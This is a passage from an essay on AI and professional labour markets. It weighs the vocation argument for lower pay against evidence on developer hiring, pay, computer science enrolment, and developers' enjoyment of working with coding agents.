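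Discipline would also work differently for software than for doctors. Doctors have a strong reason to be careful because losing their licence means losing the value of years of training. That threat can't deter software, so the penalty has to reach the company. A clinic can replace a suspended doctor, but suspending a faulty system would remove it from every clinic that relies on it. A board might hesitate to do that if those clinics had no doctors left.

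### Whether software or mathematics could adopt a licence

In 2013, the National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying, which writes the engineering licensing exams in the United States, introduced one for software engineers. It ended the exam in 2019, after only 81 people had taken it. Employers could hire programmers without a licence, so having one brought little benefit.

A general licence to write software would be hard to enforce. Pharmacists can refuse a prescription that lacks a doctor's name, but anyone can write a program at home, and a company can buy one from abroad. AI makes enforcement harder still, because people who can't program can now get working software by describing what they want.

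A state could more easily require a licensed engineer to approve software for particular uses, such as medical devices or power stations, where regulators already check what goes into service. AI may strengthen the case for this if nobody at a company has read the code. The rule would create some well-paid jobs for experienced engineers. As with the scans, though, AI could reduce the number of people needed to sign. The work reserved for engineers would also be checking, so Maya, who loved writing the ambulance program, would still earn a salary but would no longer do the work she loved.

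A licence has even less to protect in mathematics. Anyone may prove a theorem, and other mathematicians or a computer can check the proof, so readers don't need to rely on the author's credentials. A kind of licence already exists where the public does depend on mathematical judgement. American insurers must have a qualified actuary sign a statement that they have set aside enough money for future claims. No similar requirement creates jobs for research mathematicians, and the number of paid posts depends on what universities and other funders are willing to pay for.

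## Who leaves when pay or enjoyment falls

According to the vocation argument, a fall in pay can raise the average quality of a profession's work because the devoted stay while others leave.

Heyes (2003), in *The Economics of Vocation*, makes the argument about nurses, asking why hospitals that are short of nurses don't simply pay more. It rests on four premises:

1. Devoted people accept lower pay because they value the work itself.
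2. Other people take the job only if it pays more than their alternatives.
3. Devoted people do better work than a contract could force them to do.
4. Employers can't tell which applicants are devoted.

A hospital can require a nurse to give a certain number of injections, but not to give them kindly. If only devoted nurses are kind, and higher pay mainly attracts nurses who are not devoted, then higher pay makes the average nurse less kind.

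Suppose 1,000 people are qualified for a job. For 200 of them, enjoying the work is worth an extra 40 in pay, and the other 800 don't care about the work. In both groups, the value of people's alternatives is spread evenly from 0 to 200. At a wage of 100, those who enjoy the work take the job if their alternative is worth less than 140, and the others take it if theirs is worth less than 100.

| Pay | Devoted workers | Other workers | Devoted share |
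|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 140 | 400 | 26% |
| 60 | 100 | 240 | 29% |
| 20 | 60 | 80 | 43% |

Lower pay increases the share of devoted workers but reduces their number. An employer who needs 500 people may not be able to hire that many at a wage of 60. Heyes accepts that employers may have to pay more to fill their posts, and argues only that higher pay has a hidden drawback, which is that it lowers the share of devoted workers.

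The general result depends on how outside options vary. Let *F*(*x*) be the share of people whose outside option is worth less than *x*, π the devoted share of the population, *w* the wage and *v* the value of the work to a devoted person. The devoted share of the workforce is then

π*F*(*w* + *v*) / [π*F*(*w* + *v*) + (1 − π)*F*(*w*)].

A pay cut raises this share if it drives out a smaller fraction of the devoted workers than of the others. Heyes proves that this condition holds for a broad class of distributions, including the bell curve, but it can fail when many people have the same good alternative. Suppose the example also includes 100 devoted people and 400 others who could all earn 135 in finance. At a wage of 100, the job is worth 140 to the devoted people, so they take it, while the 400 others choose finance. If pay falls to 90, the job is worth only 130 to the devoted people,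 and all 100 leave to join the 400 others already in finance. The devoted share of the whole workforce falls from 38 to 27 percent.

### Skill, family and other ways to help

In *Why a well-paid nurse is a better nurse* (2006), the economists Julie Nelson and Nancy Folbre reply that devotion doesn't guarantee skill, and that good nursing depends heavily on clinical and technical knowledge. They add that Heyes's argument, taken to its extreme, would have hospitals rely on volunteers. Heyes can answer that only 40 nurses in the example would work for no pay, though all of them would be devoted.

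Nelson and Folbre also point out that a caring nurse may have a family to support. A nurse who needs 80 to pay the rent and feed two children can't accept 60, however much they love the work, but an equally devoted colleague with rich parents can. Low pay therefore selects partly for wealth, and willingness to work for little is good evidence of devotion only among people who can equally afford it.

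The point about skill is a problem for the vocation argument because able people usually have better alternatives. *Well-Paid Nurses are Good Nurses* (Fedele, 2015) reviews evidence that low pay drives them away. The pay of many British public sector workers fell sharply relative to other pay after the mid-1970s. Men who became doctors, teachers, nurses or civil servants in the early 1990s had lower test rankings than those who did in the late 1970s. Nurses' pay is almost the same across the United Kingdom, so nursing is relatively well paid where other wages are low. Hospitals in those areas attracted better nurses and had fewer deaths among emergency heart attack patients. But one study that Fedele cites found that members of the European Parliament elected after a large pay rise in 2009 had gone to less selective universities.

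Fedele objects to the premise that devoted people accept lower pay, because they do so only if they can't get the same satisfaction elsewhere. Someone who wants to help people could also become a social worker or a school counsellor, so a hospital that paid less than those jobs would lose them. Fedele thinks most nurses are motivated this way, since few people enjoy changing dressings. But the evidence is less clear. In an Estonian survey that Fedele cites, nurses' two main reasons for doing the job were that they enjoyed it and that they had fun, and a match with their personal values came third.

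The result motive is therefore easier to satisfy in another job than the craft motive. Heyes has the craft motive in mind when arguing that someone with a vocation for teaching disabled children would not be equally happy working as a banker and paying others to teach them. The vocation argument is strongest for people who love a particular activity, which AI may take over.

### Motivation and effort

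*Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents* (Besley and Ghatak, 2005) models workers who care about their organisation's mission, such as researchers who want to advance knowledge. A project succeeds with probability *e*, the worker's effort, which has a disutility of *e*²/2. If the project succeeds, the worker gets a bonus *b* and satisfaction worth θ, so the worker does best to choose effort *b* + θ. The employer gains π from success (here a sum of money, not the devoted share). If the worker's alternatives are poor and θ is less than π, the most profitable bonus is (π − θ)/2.

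If π is 0.6, a worker who doesn't care about the mission gets a bonus of 0.3 and succeeds 30 percent of the time. A worker who does care, with a θ of 0.2, gets a bonus of 0.2 but succeeds 40 percent of the time. This supports Heyes's premise that devoted people do better work, and explains why employers can offer them smaller bonuses. When workers have good alternatives, the employer must raise the bonus to keep them.

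An employer who relies on workers' motivation can lose it by changing the mission. If new managers do this and the devoted worker's θ falls to zero while the bonus stays at 0.2, the chance of success falls from 40 to 20 percent. Besley and Ghatak note that a change of government can demotivate public officials in this way, and that staff who are well matched to a mission may resist innovation.

A company that adopts AI could meet the same resistance if its staff see the way they work as part of the mission. But workers in the model get their satisfaction from a project's success. People who care only about the result should welcome AI if it makes success more likely.

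### Experiments in Mexico, Zambia and Uganda

If Heyes is right, a job advert that offers more pay should attract a less devoted group of applicants. Economists have tested this in real recruitment drives.

In *Strengthening State Capabilities* (2013), Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi studied a Mexican government programme that was hiring 350 community development agents for poor and often violent areas. The programme advertised the same job in 106 places, offering 5,000 pesos a month (about $500) in 65 chosen at random and 3,750 pesos in the other 41. In all, 2,254 applicants took a three-hour exam that measured intelligence, personality and motivation.

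Higher pay attracted more able applicants. On average, they had earned 820 pesos a month more in their previous jobs than applicants at the lower wage, and scored half a point higher on a 12-point intelligence test. They also scored slightly higher on a questionnaire about public service motivation, by about a tenth of a standard deviation. Applicants may exaggerate their public spirit when they want a job, but Dal Bó and colleagues found no sign that this distorted the comparison. However, the share who had done charity work in the past year was about 10 percentage points lower at the higher wage, and volunteering hardly differed.

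Higher pay also helped fill posts. Of the people the programme selected for an offer at the lower wage, 43 percent took the job. The higher wage raised this share by 15 percentage points. The study does not report how well the recruits did the job.

In *Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent*, Ashraf, Bandiera and colleagues (2020) followed health workers whom Zambia recruited in 2010 to visit households in remote areas. In a random half of the country's 48 districts, recruitment posters stressed the chance of a career as a nurse or clinical officer. In the other half, they stressed service to the community. No poster mentioned pay. All recruits then trained together for a year and learned about the same career opportunities, so later differences in their work should come from who applied, not from what they expected to gain.

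The career posters attracted applicants with better exam results. These applicants scored slightly lower on a measure of commitment to the community (2.34 against 2.51), but this gap could easily be due to chance. The selection panels gave most weight to skill, so the recruits in the career districts were more talented and about equally committed. They made 29 percent more household visits and held twice as many community meetings. The share of young children who were underweight was 25 percent lower in the areas they served.

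Ashraf and colleagues explain this with a model in which more talented people have better alternatives. Someone who could earn well elsewhere will apply for a modest health job only if they care a lot about the community, so the most able applicants are also the most devoted. Better prospects in the health job attract more people like this. By the same reasoning, a pay cut could drive out people who are both able and devoted, as in the finance example.

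In Uganda, higher pay did discourage devoted applicants. In *Financial Incentives as Signals*, Deserranno (2019) varied the earnings that the development organisation BRAC advertised for village health promoters. Among the 6,845 women asked about the job, higher advertised earnings made it seem less beneficial to the community. Among the 4,863 women who could apply, higher advertised earnings attracted 36 percent more applicants, but fewer of the most socially motivated women applied. Deserranno found that such women stay longer and do better work.

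These results differ partly because the jobs differ. The Ugandan promoters combined health work with commercial activities, so women may have taken high earnings as a sign that the job was mostly selling. They would be less likely to suspect that of a government post in Mexico or Zambia. Hiring methods also matter, because if employers pick the most able applicants, as in Zambia, the people hired may be just as devoted even when the average applicant is less so. Changing who applies may not always matter much, since *Effects of economic and social incentives on bureaucratic quality* reports little effect from recruitment but finds that community monitoring and financial incentives make a difference.

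The evidence is less direct for software engineers, mathematicians and doctors whose pay falls. All three experiments changed what people knew before they applied, and none cut the pay of people already in the job. Someone with ten years in a profession won't conclude from a pay cut that the work is less useful than they thought. Ashraf and colleagues cite the closest thing to a pay cut, a result from Uganda in which promoters who found that they would earn less than expected were 14 percentage points more likely to drop out within two years. The result doesn't show whether the devoted promoters were more likely to stay.

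Many of the people in these studies also had poor alternatives. Only 14 percent of the Mexican applicants had a job when they applied, and just over half of the qualified Zambians had no paid work. A software engineer with several possible employers can leave more easily, so a company that cuts pay is more likely to lose its best engineers.

The experiments also measured devotion to other people, which is more typical of doctors than of people who love proving theorems. The Zambian hiring process is a closer match for mathematics, because universities choose from many applicants for each post and care most about ability. Even if lower pay made the average applicant more devoted, the people universities hired might not be more devoted, since the best applicants may have been devoted already.

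### When AI changes the work itself

AI can change both pay and how enjoyable the work is, whereas the vocation argument assumes that only pay falls. Heyes's model allows for this by including γ, the fraction of the day that nurses spend with patients. Devoted nurses enjoy only this part, so the job is worth *w* + γ*v* to them. Heyes concludes that if nursing is a vocation, hospitals should pay less than a standard analysis suggests but give nurses more time with patients. AI raises γ if it does the paperwork and lowers it if it does the part people love.

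The next table uses the original 1,000 people. Pay rises to 120 or falls to 80, and the value devoted people place on the work rises to 60 or falls to zero. When pay rises, the totals include people who join.

| Pay | Enjoyment | Devoted workers | Other workers | Devoted share | Who leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40 (at the start) | 140 | 400 | 26% | – |
| Up | Up | 180 | 480 | 27% | nobody |
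| Up | Down | 120 | 480 | 20% | 20 devoted workers |
| Down | Up | 140 | 320 | 30% | 80 others |
| Down | Down | 80 | 320 | 20% | 60 devoted workers and 80 others |

The vocation argument works best when pay falls and enjoyment rises. In that case, all the devoted workers stay and 20 percent of the others leave. If pay and enjoyment both fall, 43 percent of the devoted leave, compared with 20 percent of the others. Higher pay can make up for lost enjoyment, but only for workers whose alternatives are not too good.

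Even if pay stays at 100, 40 of the 140 devoted workers leave when they lose the enjoyable tasks, while none of the workers outside the devoted group do. These 40 had turned down alternatives worth between 100 and 140 because they loved the work. The other 100 devoted workers also lose something they value, but they stay because they have no better alternative.

Loving the craft is therefore not enough to make someone leave when the craft disappears. For example, Priya is a programmer who valued writing code at 40. She now supervises AI for the same pay of 100, and neither likes nor dislikes supervising. If her best alternative is a dull job that pays 90, she stays, as would a colleague who had never cared about writing code. Like Chen in the earlier example, she leaves if her best alternative is a job she would enjoy enough to value at 110 in total. She also leaves for the dull job if she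 dislikes supervising and values it at −15, because her current job is then worth 85 to her.

Among people whose alternatives pay the same, those who love the craft are therefore more likely than others to leave only if they would enjoy the alternative more or dislike supervising machines more. Both are plausible, since someone who likes making things may enjoy carpentry and hate checking a machine's work. If all the devoted workers in the example valued supervising at −20, only 80 of them would stay at a wage of 100. They would then make up 17 percent of the workforce, less than their share of the original 1,000. But if AI also takes over the enjoyable tasks in the jobs they might move to, they have less reason to leave.

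An employer can lose the benefit of devotion even if nobody resigns. In Heyes's model, devoted nurses do better work than other nurses only when they are with patients. Priya may likewise have tested her own code very carefully but do only what her contract requires when she checks a machine's. A colleague with a strong result motive still has a reason to check carefully, because they care whether the program works.

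### People who never did the old work

Someone who starts work after AI has taken over the enjoyable tasks doesn't miss them and compares the job as it now is with their alternatives. A newcomer who likes directing several AI agents at once might value supervising at 10, even though Priya values it at −15.

Some newcomers already have experience of the craft, though. Many programmers wrote code for fun as teenagers, and mathematics students have usually enjoyed solving problems by hand. Those who love doing this may see that the job no longer includes it and choose another career. Resignation figures would not count them, and so would understate the number of people the profession loses.

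Newcomers also have to pay for their training, while that cost is sunk for people already in the job. A profession can therefore keep workers who miss the old work but fail to attract newcomers who would like the new work slightly more than those workers do.

If enough newcomers enter, they gradually replace the people who miss the old work as those people leave or retire. Average job satisfaction can then recover even if no individual has come to like the job more. Someone who compares only survey averages could wrongly conclude that AI has made the work more enjoyable.

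## Software: jobs, pay and new entrants

Software developers have no licence to protect their jobs, and AI can do much of their work. Yet the number of experienced developers in American payroll data has kept growing. People looking for a first job have lost the most.

### Fewer jobs for young developers

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) tracks employment with records from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. The sample contains the same firms in every month from January 2021 to June 2026, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees each month. The paper divides occupations into five groups by exposure to AI and measures how employment has changed since November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

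By June 2026, the number of workers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups of occupations and risen by about 10 percent in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed groups was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the other three, a gap that had widened from 15 percent in July 2025. Older workers show no comparable gap. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reported 16 percent in the November 2025 version of the study, but they used a different method, so that figure isn't comparable with the 19 percent.

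Developers are in the most exposed group. In a newsletter about the study's first version, Sivan reports that the number of developers aged 22 to 25 fell by 20 percent between October 2022 and July 2025. In July 2026, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard* still showed a large fall in that age group, modest falls among slightly older developers, and growth among the rest.

Young people in exposed occupations leave their jobs less often than in 2022, as most workers do, and the gap with less exposed occupations comes from hiring. The fall in numbers therefore doesn't show that young developers have stopped wanting the work. Those who have jobs may be staying because they see few openings elsewhere, so the low rate of leaving doesn't show that they like the work either.

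When hiring slows, the youngest age group shrinks first even if nobody loses a job. Suppose a company has 100 developers aged 22 to 25, evenly spread by age, and hires 25 new graduates a year to replace the 25 who turn 26. If it hires only 13 a year, it has 88 developers in that group after one year and 76 after two, while the number of older developers keeps growing. A general hiring slump could therefore look like an effect of AI, particularly in occupations that people enter at 22 with a degree. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues find a similar gap among workers aged 18 to 21 and in occupations that don't usually require a degree, where this explanation is less convincing.

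### Developers' pay

Pay has changed much less than employment. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find little difference in base pay growth between occupations more and less exposed to AI. For a time, base pay grew somewhat faster for developers aged 22 to 25 than for older ones. This could be partly because the lowest-paying companies stopped hiring. If two companies hire equal numbers of new developers, and one pays them 150 while the other pays 80, the average is 115. If the second company stops hiring, the average for new developers rises to 150, although nobody gets a raise.

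To reduce this problem, Brynjolfsson and colleagues looked separately at people who stayed at the same firm and at new hires. Among those who stayed, pay grew slightly more slowly in more exposed jobs, whatever the worker's age. Starting pay for young workers showed no clear link with exposure. These figures leave out bonuses and company shares, which can be a large part of a developer's pay, so they would not show a cut in either.

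Developers' salaries have therefore changed less than students' chances of earning them. Suppose a developer earns 100 and someone who fails to become one earns 60. If nine in ten students succeed, they earn 96 on average. If only six in ten succeed, the average falls to 84, an eighth less, even though developers' salaries have not changed.

### Pandemic hiring, interest rates and taxes

The fall in hiring has other possible causes besides AI. Technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic and may have ended up with too many developers. Interest rates rose from March 2022, which made new projects more expensive to finance. A tax change in 2022 stopped American companies from immediately deducting the full cost of developing software.

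The timing suggests that pandemic hiring and interest rates were not the main causes of the decline. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the most exposed occupations rose by about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed during the pandemic, but that gain was gone by November 2022. If companies had only been reversing their pandemic hiring, the decline should have ended there, but relative employment fell another 17 points and kept falling after interest rates had peaked.

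Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, accept that interest rates affect overall employment but argue that rates don't explain why entry-level hiring fell so much more. Adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates barely changes their main estimate. However, the sensitivity measure uses pre-2020 data and mainly reflects goods-producing industries, so it may miss some of the effect of interest rates on software companies.

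Brynjolfsson and colleagues also get similar results when they leave out computer occupations or technology firms, which they see as evidence against the tax explanation. The test suggests that a tax on software development isn't why companies hired fewer young accountants and receptionists. But it can't show why companies hired fewer developers, because it leaves developers out.

In *AI and Coder Employment*, Crane and Soto (2026) used a government survey to study programmers of all ages. To adjust for industries growing or shrinking, they calculated how many programmers there would be if each industry had kept the same proportion of them. After this adjustment, they found that programmer employment has grown about 3 percentage points a year more slowly since ChatGPT's release than before. A slump in the technology industry can't explain this, but the tax change might, because it made software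 development more expensive in every industry.

Raymond and Dillon (2026), in *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*, separated the effect of AI from these other causes by studying 5,425 large companies that used GitHub, a platform for storing and reviewing code. In January 2023, GitHub began selling businesses an AI coding assistant called Copilot. Each company already had a date for reviewing its GitHub contract, and GitHub could use the review to offer Copilot. Interest rates and taxes should have affected companies with early and late reviews alike, so differences in hiring between them should come from Copilot.

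The review increased the share of companies using Copilot a year later by 19 percentage points and lowered technical hiring by about 8 percent on average. Since only about one company in five adopted Copilot because of the review, hiring at those companies must have fallen by much more. Raymond and Dillon estimate that it fell by 36 percent, with an uncertainty range of 3 to 65 percent, and by 45 percent for junior software engineers. They detected no change in the number of people leaving.

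The natural experiment is the best evidence that AI itself reduces the hiring of young developers. A simple before-and-after comparison would have suggested the opposite, because companies employed 1.8 percent more software engineers after adopting Copilot, but these companies were already growing. The experiment's data end in June 2025, however, and AI agents have become far more capable since then.

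Other data show smaller effects. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, finds that unemployment has risen by 0.77 percentage points since 2022 in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI, and by 0.85 points in the least exposed fifth. But these figures cover workers of all ages, and a graduate who has never worked as a developer doesn't count as an unemployed developer.

The payroll data may also exaggerate the effect on the whole economy. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap in employment growth between the least and most exposed young workers was 13 percentage points in the ADP sample. In a large census survey it was 2 points, which could be due to chance. The two sources disagree mostly about education, health care and public administration. In professional, information and financial services, which employ many developers, they show similar gaps, of 23 and 21 points. The ADP sample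 is therefore probably a better guide to software than to the economy as a whole.

Education and remote work are harder to separate from AI. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjust for the share of graduates in each occupation, their estimate of the gap by June 2026 falls from 18 points to 9. The pandemic may have left graduates less prepared by disrupting their schooling, or AI may be especially good at applying what people learn in formal education. Lambert and Schindler found in online career profiles and job adverts that remote work accounts for much of AI's apparent effect, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues did not find this in the payroll data.

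The Stanford Digital Economy Lab thinks factors other than AI probably caused the declines before 2024. AI is therefore unlikely to explain all of the 20 percent fall in young developers' employment up to July 2025.

### Whether cheaper code creates jobs

If AI helps each developer produce more, software becomes cheaper to make. Whether employers then need fewer developers depends on how much more software people buy when its price falls, which economists call the price elasticity of demand. At an elasticity of 1, a price cut of 1 percent raises sales by about 1 percent. The table shows how many developers employers would need for every 100 they had before, assuming that developers' pay is the only cost of making software and that prices fall in proportion to that cost.

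| Output per developer | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 1 | Elasticity 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 percent higher | 88 | 100 | 114 |
| Twice as high | 71 | 100 | 141 |

TPRI (2026), a research group at Boston University, argues that demand for software has been elastic enough that better tools have increased the number of developers. Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) are similarly optimistic about the profession in *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*. Crane and Soto think cheaper code is more likely to create jobs in the long run, because businesses need time to develop new products. Hiring could therefore fall before it rises.

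Developers can produce more code with AI. In June 2025, the technology chief of a software company set a goal of doubling the number of pull requests (sets of code changes submitted for review) per engineer within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at the company from January 2024 to April 2026. The number of pull requests per developer hardly changed when the company set the goal. It rose by about 12 percent when a developer began to use AI and kept rising with practice, until the company reached its target in the tenth month. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the increase, and the average pull request also became larger.

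Each reviewer at the company then had twice as much code to check. Automated review soon covered more changes than human review did, and people increasingly approved changes without comment. The share of changes that developers had to reverse didn't rise, so there was no clear sign of worse quality. He and colleagues see the company as an unusually favourable case because it didn't limit the use of AI tools. Developers also chose when to start using AI, which makes the exact size of its effect uncertain.

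Junior and senior developers had similar gains from AI tools, so the tools don't seem to make juniors less productive relative to seniors. Companies may hire fewer juniors because review now limits how much a company can produce. If experienced engineers do most of the reviewing, another junior adds to their load, while another senior engineer can share it. Companies can also give AI the simple tasks that juniors used to do while they learned.

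AI tools have increased the amount of code developers write more than the amount of software they release. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) used data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers to compare people who adopted AI tools with similar developers a year earlier. Tools that complete code as a developer types raised the number of commits, or saved sets of changes, by about 40 percent. The total increase was 140 percent with agents that work alongside the developer and 180 percent with agents that work alone. But developers worked on only 50 percent more projects and released only 30 percent more software.

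Demirer and colleagues explain the difference with a model in which people must still review the code and prepare it for release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and this human work, which means that more of one is a poor substitute for the other. If code *C* and human work *H* matter equally, the amount of finished software is

(½*C*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3).

If both start at 1, doubling the code raises the amount of finished software by 21 percent, and unlimited code raises it by only 26 percent. Employers still need people for the remaining work, at least until AI can do that too.

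There is little sign so far that people use more software. Demirer and colleagues found more new apps across four large app marketplaces, but total use of new apps in their first three months, measured by ratings or downloads, did not increase. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need more time to find them. App marketplaces also leave out most software that businesses order for their own use. This gap is large, because Crane and Soto find that about 40 percent of programmers work in computer systems design and related services, which include much of the contract work for other companies.

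### Fewer computer science students

Fewer American students are studying computer science, and more are studying health subjects. The table shows changes in enrolment from a year earlier, using the National Student Clearinghouse Research Center's *Final Spring Enrollment Trends* (2026) and early autumn figures from its *Preliminary Fall Enrollment Trends* (2026).

| | Computer science, spring 2026 | Computer science, autumn 2026 | Health, autumn 2026 |
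|---|---|---|---|
| Four-year undergraduate | −8.4% | −12.4% | +6.2% |
| Two-year undergraduate | −11.2% | −12.3% | +4.3% |
| Graduate | – | −10.4% | +2.0% |

In spring 2026, undergraduate enrolment in health professions grew by 6.0 to 7.1 percent, depending on the type of college and degree. Total undergraduate enrolment rose by 0.6 percent in the autumn, so the decline in computer science enrolment doesn't reflect a general shortage of students.

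The number of new computer science students may have fallen by much more than 12 percent, because the totals include people who enrolled years earlier. In a course with four equal classes, total enrolment falls by about 12 percent if the new class is half the usual size and nobody drops out. But some of the decline comes from students who drop out. According to the National Student Clearinghouse's *Computer Science Enrollment Is Cooling* (2026), 85.0 percent of those who began a bachelor's degree in computer science in autumn 2024 returned to college the next autumn, the lowest rate among the ten largest fields. The rate in engineering was 93.1 percent.

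Graduate enrolment in computer science fell by 14.0 percent in autumn 2025 and 10.4 percent in autumn 2026, or about 23 percent over the two years. Part of this decline may have little to do with AI. In spring 2026, the number of international graduate students in all subjects fell by 4.3 percent, or 7,000. The EDU Ledger's *Fall College Enrollment Holds Steady as Master’s Programs Slide, Clearinghouse Finds* (2026) also mentions the cost of study and limits on federal loans for graduate students. The enrolment figures don't show how much of the fall in computer science was due to fewer international students.

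Enrolment at two-year colleges is better evidence of the effect of AI, because these colleges mainly teach local students. Their computer science enrolment fell by 12.3 percent in autumn 2026, slightly more than graduate enrolment did, and a fall in international students can't explain most of that decline.

Recent graduates chose computer science when jobs were plentiful. *Computer science grads focus on AI skills in choppy job market* (Associated Press, 2026) puts the unemployment rate among recent graduates in computer science and computer engineering at about 7.1 percent. It attributes this partly to the large number of students who enrolled during the boom, as the cobweb model would predict. Graduates in philosophy and art history are more likely to have a job, though not necessarily one that requires their degree.

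Jack Zemke, a computer science student at Tulane University, sent out hundreds of applications and got almost no response. Days before graduating, he met an employee of a civil engineering firm that wanted someone to promote AI to its staff. He worked there for a year and then joined an AI start-up. Universities told the Associated Press that most graduates eventually find work, increasingly at smaller businesses that need help with AI.

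Colleges face a similar problem because they expanded when demand was high. MarketWatch's *Colleges raced to build massive computer-science departments* (2026) describes this boom and bust, using the Neumont College of Computer Science in Salt Lake City as an example.

### Why students stay away

Enrolment figures don't record students' reasons. Some may expect too few jobs or lower pay, while others may think AI will do the part of the work they would enjoy.

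Nova Learning's *Student Interest Is Shifting From Computer Science & AI Toward Engineering* (2026) reports the main academic interest of 463 secondary school students in 2025 and 677 in 2026. The share choosing computer science or AI fell from 42.3 to 27.9 percent, while engineering nearly doubled to 23.0 percent, mostly because of aerospace and mechanical engineering. Within computing, software and data science lost 44 percent of their share, while cybersecurity and the design of software for human users held up best. All the students had filled in forms from one mentoring company, so they may not be typical.

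Students might choose mechanical engineering because they worry about finding a job and AI seems less able to do this work, or because they like making things and expect to do more of the making themselves. Engineering also pays well, so the change is not evidence that students care less about money than before.

The share of computer science students who returned for a second year was 1.3 percentage points lower among those who started in 2024 than among those who started in 2022. If the slump mainly put off people attracted by the pay, the remaining students should be more devoted to the subject, as the vocation argument predicts, and might therefore be less likely to drop out. The lower return rate is only weak evidence against the argument, because job prospects also worsened while these students were studying. The measure also counts only people who leave college, not those who change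 to another subject.

An experiment like Wiswall and Zafar's could help separate these motives. Researchers could give some school-leavers accurate information about developers' pay and chances of finding work, and tell others what developers now do each day. They could then see which information changes more students' plans. Students put off by the shortage of jobs would probably choose software if hiring recovered, but those put off because they want to write code themselves might not.

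## Software: how AI changes the work developers like

Working developers know from experience how AI has changed their job, while students who avoid software because they want to write code themselves are guessing. In Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026), a survey by the question-and-answer site for programmers, 59 percent of developers used AI agents, almost twice the share in the site's previous annual survey. Many developers enjoy working with agents, others miss writing code, and some say they do both.

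### From writing code to directing agents

A developer who adds a feature by hand splits the problem into parts, writes the code, steps through it to find mistakes, and asks a colleague when stuck. With an agent, the developer describes the feature and decides how much the agent may do alone. The agent writes and runs the code, sometimes pausing for the developer to approve a command or file change. The developer then reads the result and accepts it, corrects it or starts again.

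Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use agents. Just over half watched the agent's output and stepped in when needed, most often because the agent had misunderstood the task. But 69 percent agreed that line-by-line review can't keep up with the amount of code agents write.

Developers have handed over more of the work as agents have improved. *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (Ververs, Dadkhah and Prechelt, 2026) found that early adopters in 2025 gave agents only supporting roles. By 2026 agents did much more, though people remained responsible for the result. Some developers divided the work by personal preference rather than for engineering reasons.

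*Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (Mali, Leinonen and Edwards, 2026) cites a survey of 481 programmers who enjoyed building new features most and were least willing to hand that work over. They most wanted to hand over writing tests and documentation. Other developers found fixing bugs more satisfying than their work in general. An older survey of more than 2,000 developers found that being stuck on a problem was one of the most frequent causes of unhappiness. An agent that writes tests and helps developers when they are stuck should therefore make the job more pleasant, while one that builds features takes away the part the 481 programmers enjoyed most.

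Anthropic (2025), which develops the Claude models, found that building new features made up a growing share of its own staff's use of its coding agent, Claude Code. Between February and August 2025, that share rose from 14 to 37 percent, and the share for design and planning rose from 1 to 10 percent. These figures don't show how much feature work people still did by hand.

### Developers who enjoy agents

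The most enthusiastic answers come from *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (Huang, Reyna and colleagues, 2025), which surveyed 99 experienced developers. They rated their enjoyment of working with agents, compared with working without them, at an average of 5.1 on a scale from 1 (extremely displeased) to 6 (extremely pleased). Agents allowed one respondent with a disability to write software again. These developers also kept much of the work. On average they changed the agent's code about half the time, and 50 of the 99 mentioned deciding the requirements and design themselves.

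Huang and colleagues deliberately recruited people interested in AI by emailing 4,141 users of AI-related projects on GitHub, of whom 6 percent replied. Developers who had tried agents and gone back to writing code by hand had little reason to be on that list or to answer. All but two of the 99 participants were men.

Wu and colleagues recruited more broadly a year later, through social media, referrals and a paid survey platform. Of the respondents, 72 percent agreed that agents made coding more enjoyable, and 83 percent agreed that agents reduced their workload. But 63 percent found at least five of ten supervision tasks very or extremely demanding, and reading code they had not written was the most demanding. One respondent described a change in "how engineering fatigue feels over a long work week". The sample included only people who were still using agents, so it left out those most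 likely to disagree that agents made coding more enjoyable.

The wording of the question matters too, because a developer could enjoy working with an agent and still feel that they had made nothing. In *Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment* (2026), a field study, nearly half of the participants disagreed that AI makes their work more fulfilling. They valued it mainly for saving time.

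Developers can like AI tools without liking their jobs. In Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026), 62 percent of respondents viewed AI tools favourably, but only 22 percent were happy at work, while 33 percent were unhappy and the rest "complacent". The share who were happy had been 20 percent in 2024 and 24 percent in 2025, according to Stack Overflow's *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025). Stack Overflow presents the 2026 figure as a decline, but it was still slightly higher than in 2024, when far fewer developers used agents.

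Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) reports that 71 percent of respondents who use AI daily view it favourably. Daily use may be a cause or a result of liking the tools. The survey had more than 30,000 respondents but may still be unrepresentative, because programmers who now take all their questions to AI have less reason to visit Stack Overflow and see the invitation.

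### The same person with and without AI

Mali and colleagues asked 48 people, mostly software engineers, to rate 26 statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Each person rated the statements twice, once for programming with AI and once for programming without it, which avoided comparing different people.

| Statement | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| I enter a deep focus in which time passes unnoticed | 4.25 | 3.02 |
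| I control the design of the code | 4.54 | 3.38 |
| I talk through technical problems with colleagues | 4.00 | 3.06 |
| I lose track of what code is supposed to do | 2.85 | 3.73 |
| I switch between tasks | 3.40 | 3.96 |
| I write large blocks of original code | 3.44 | 3.52 |

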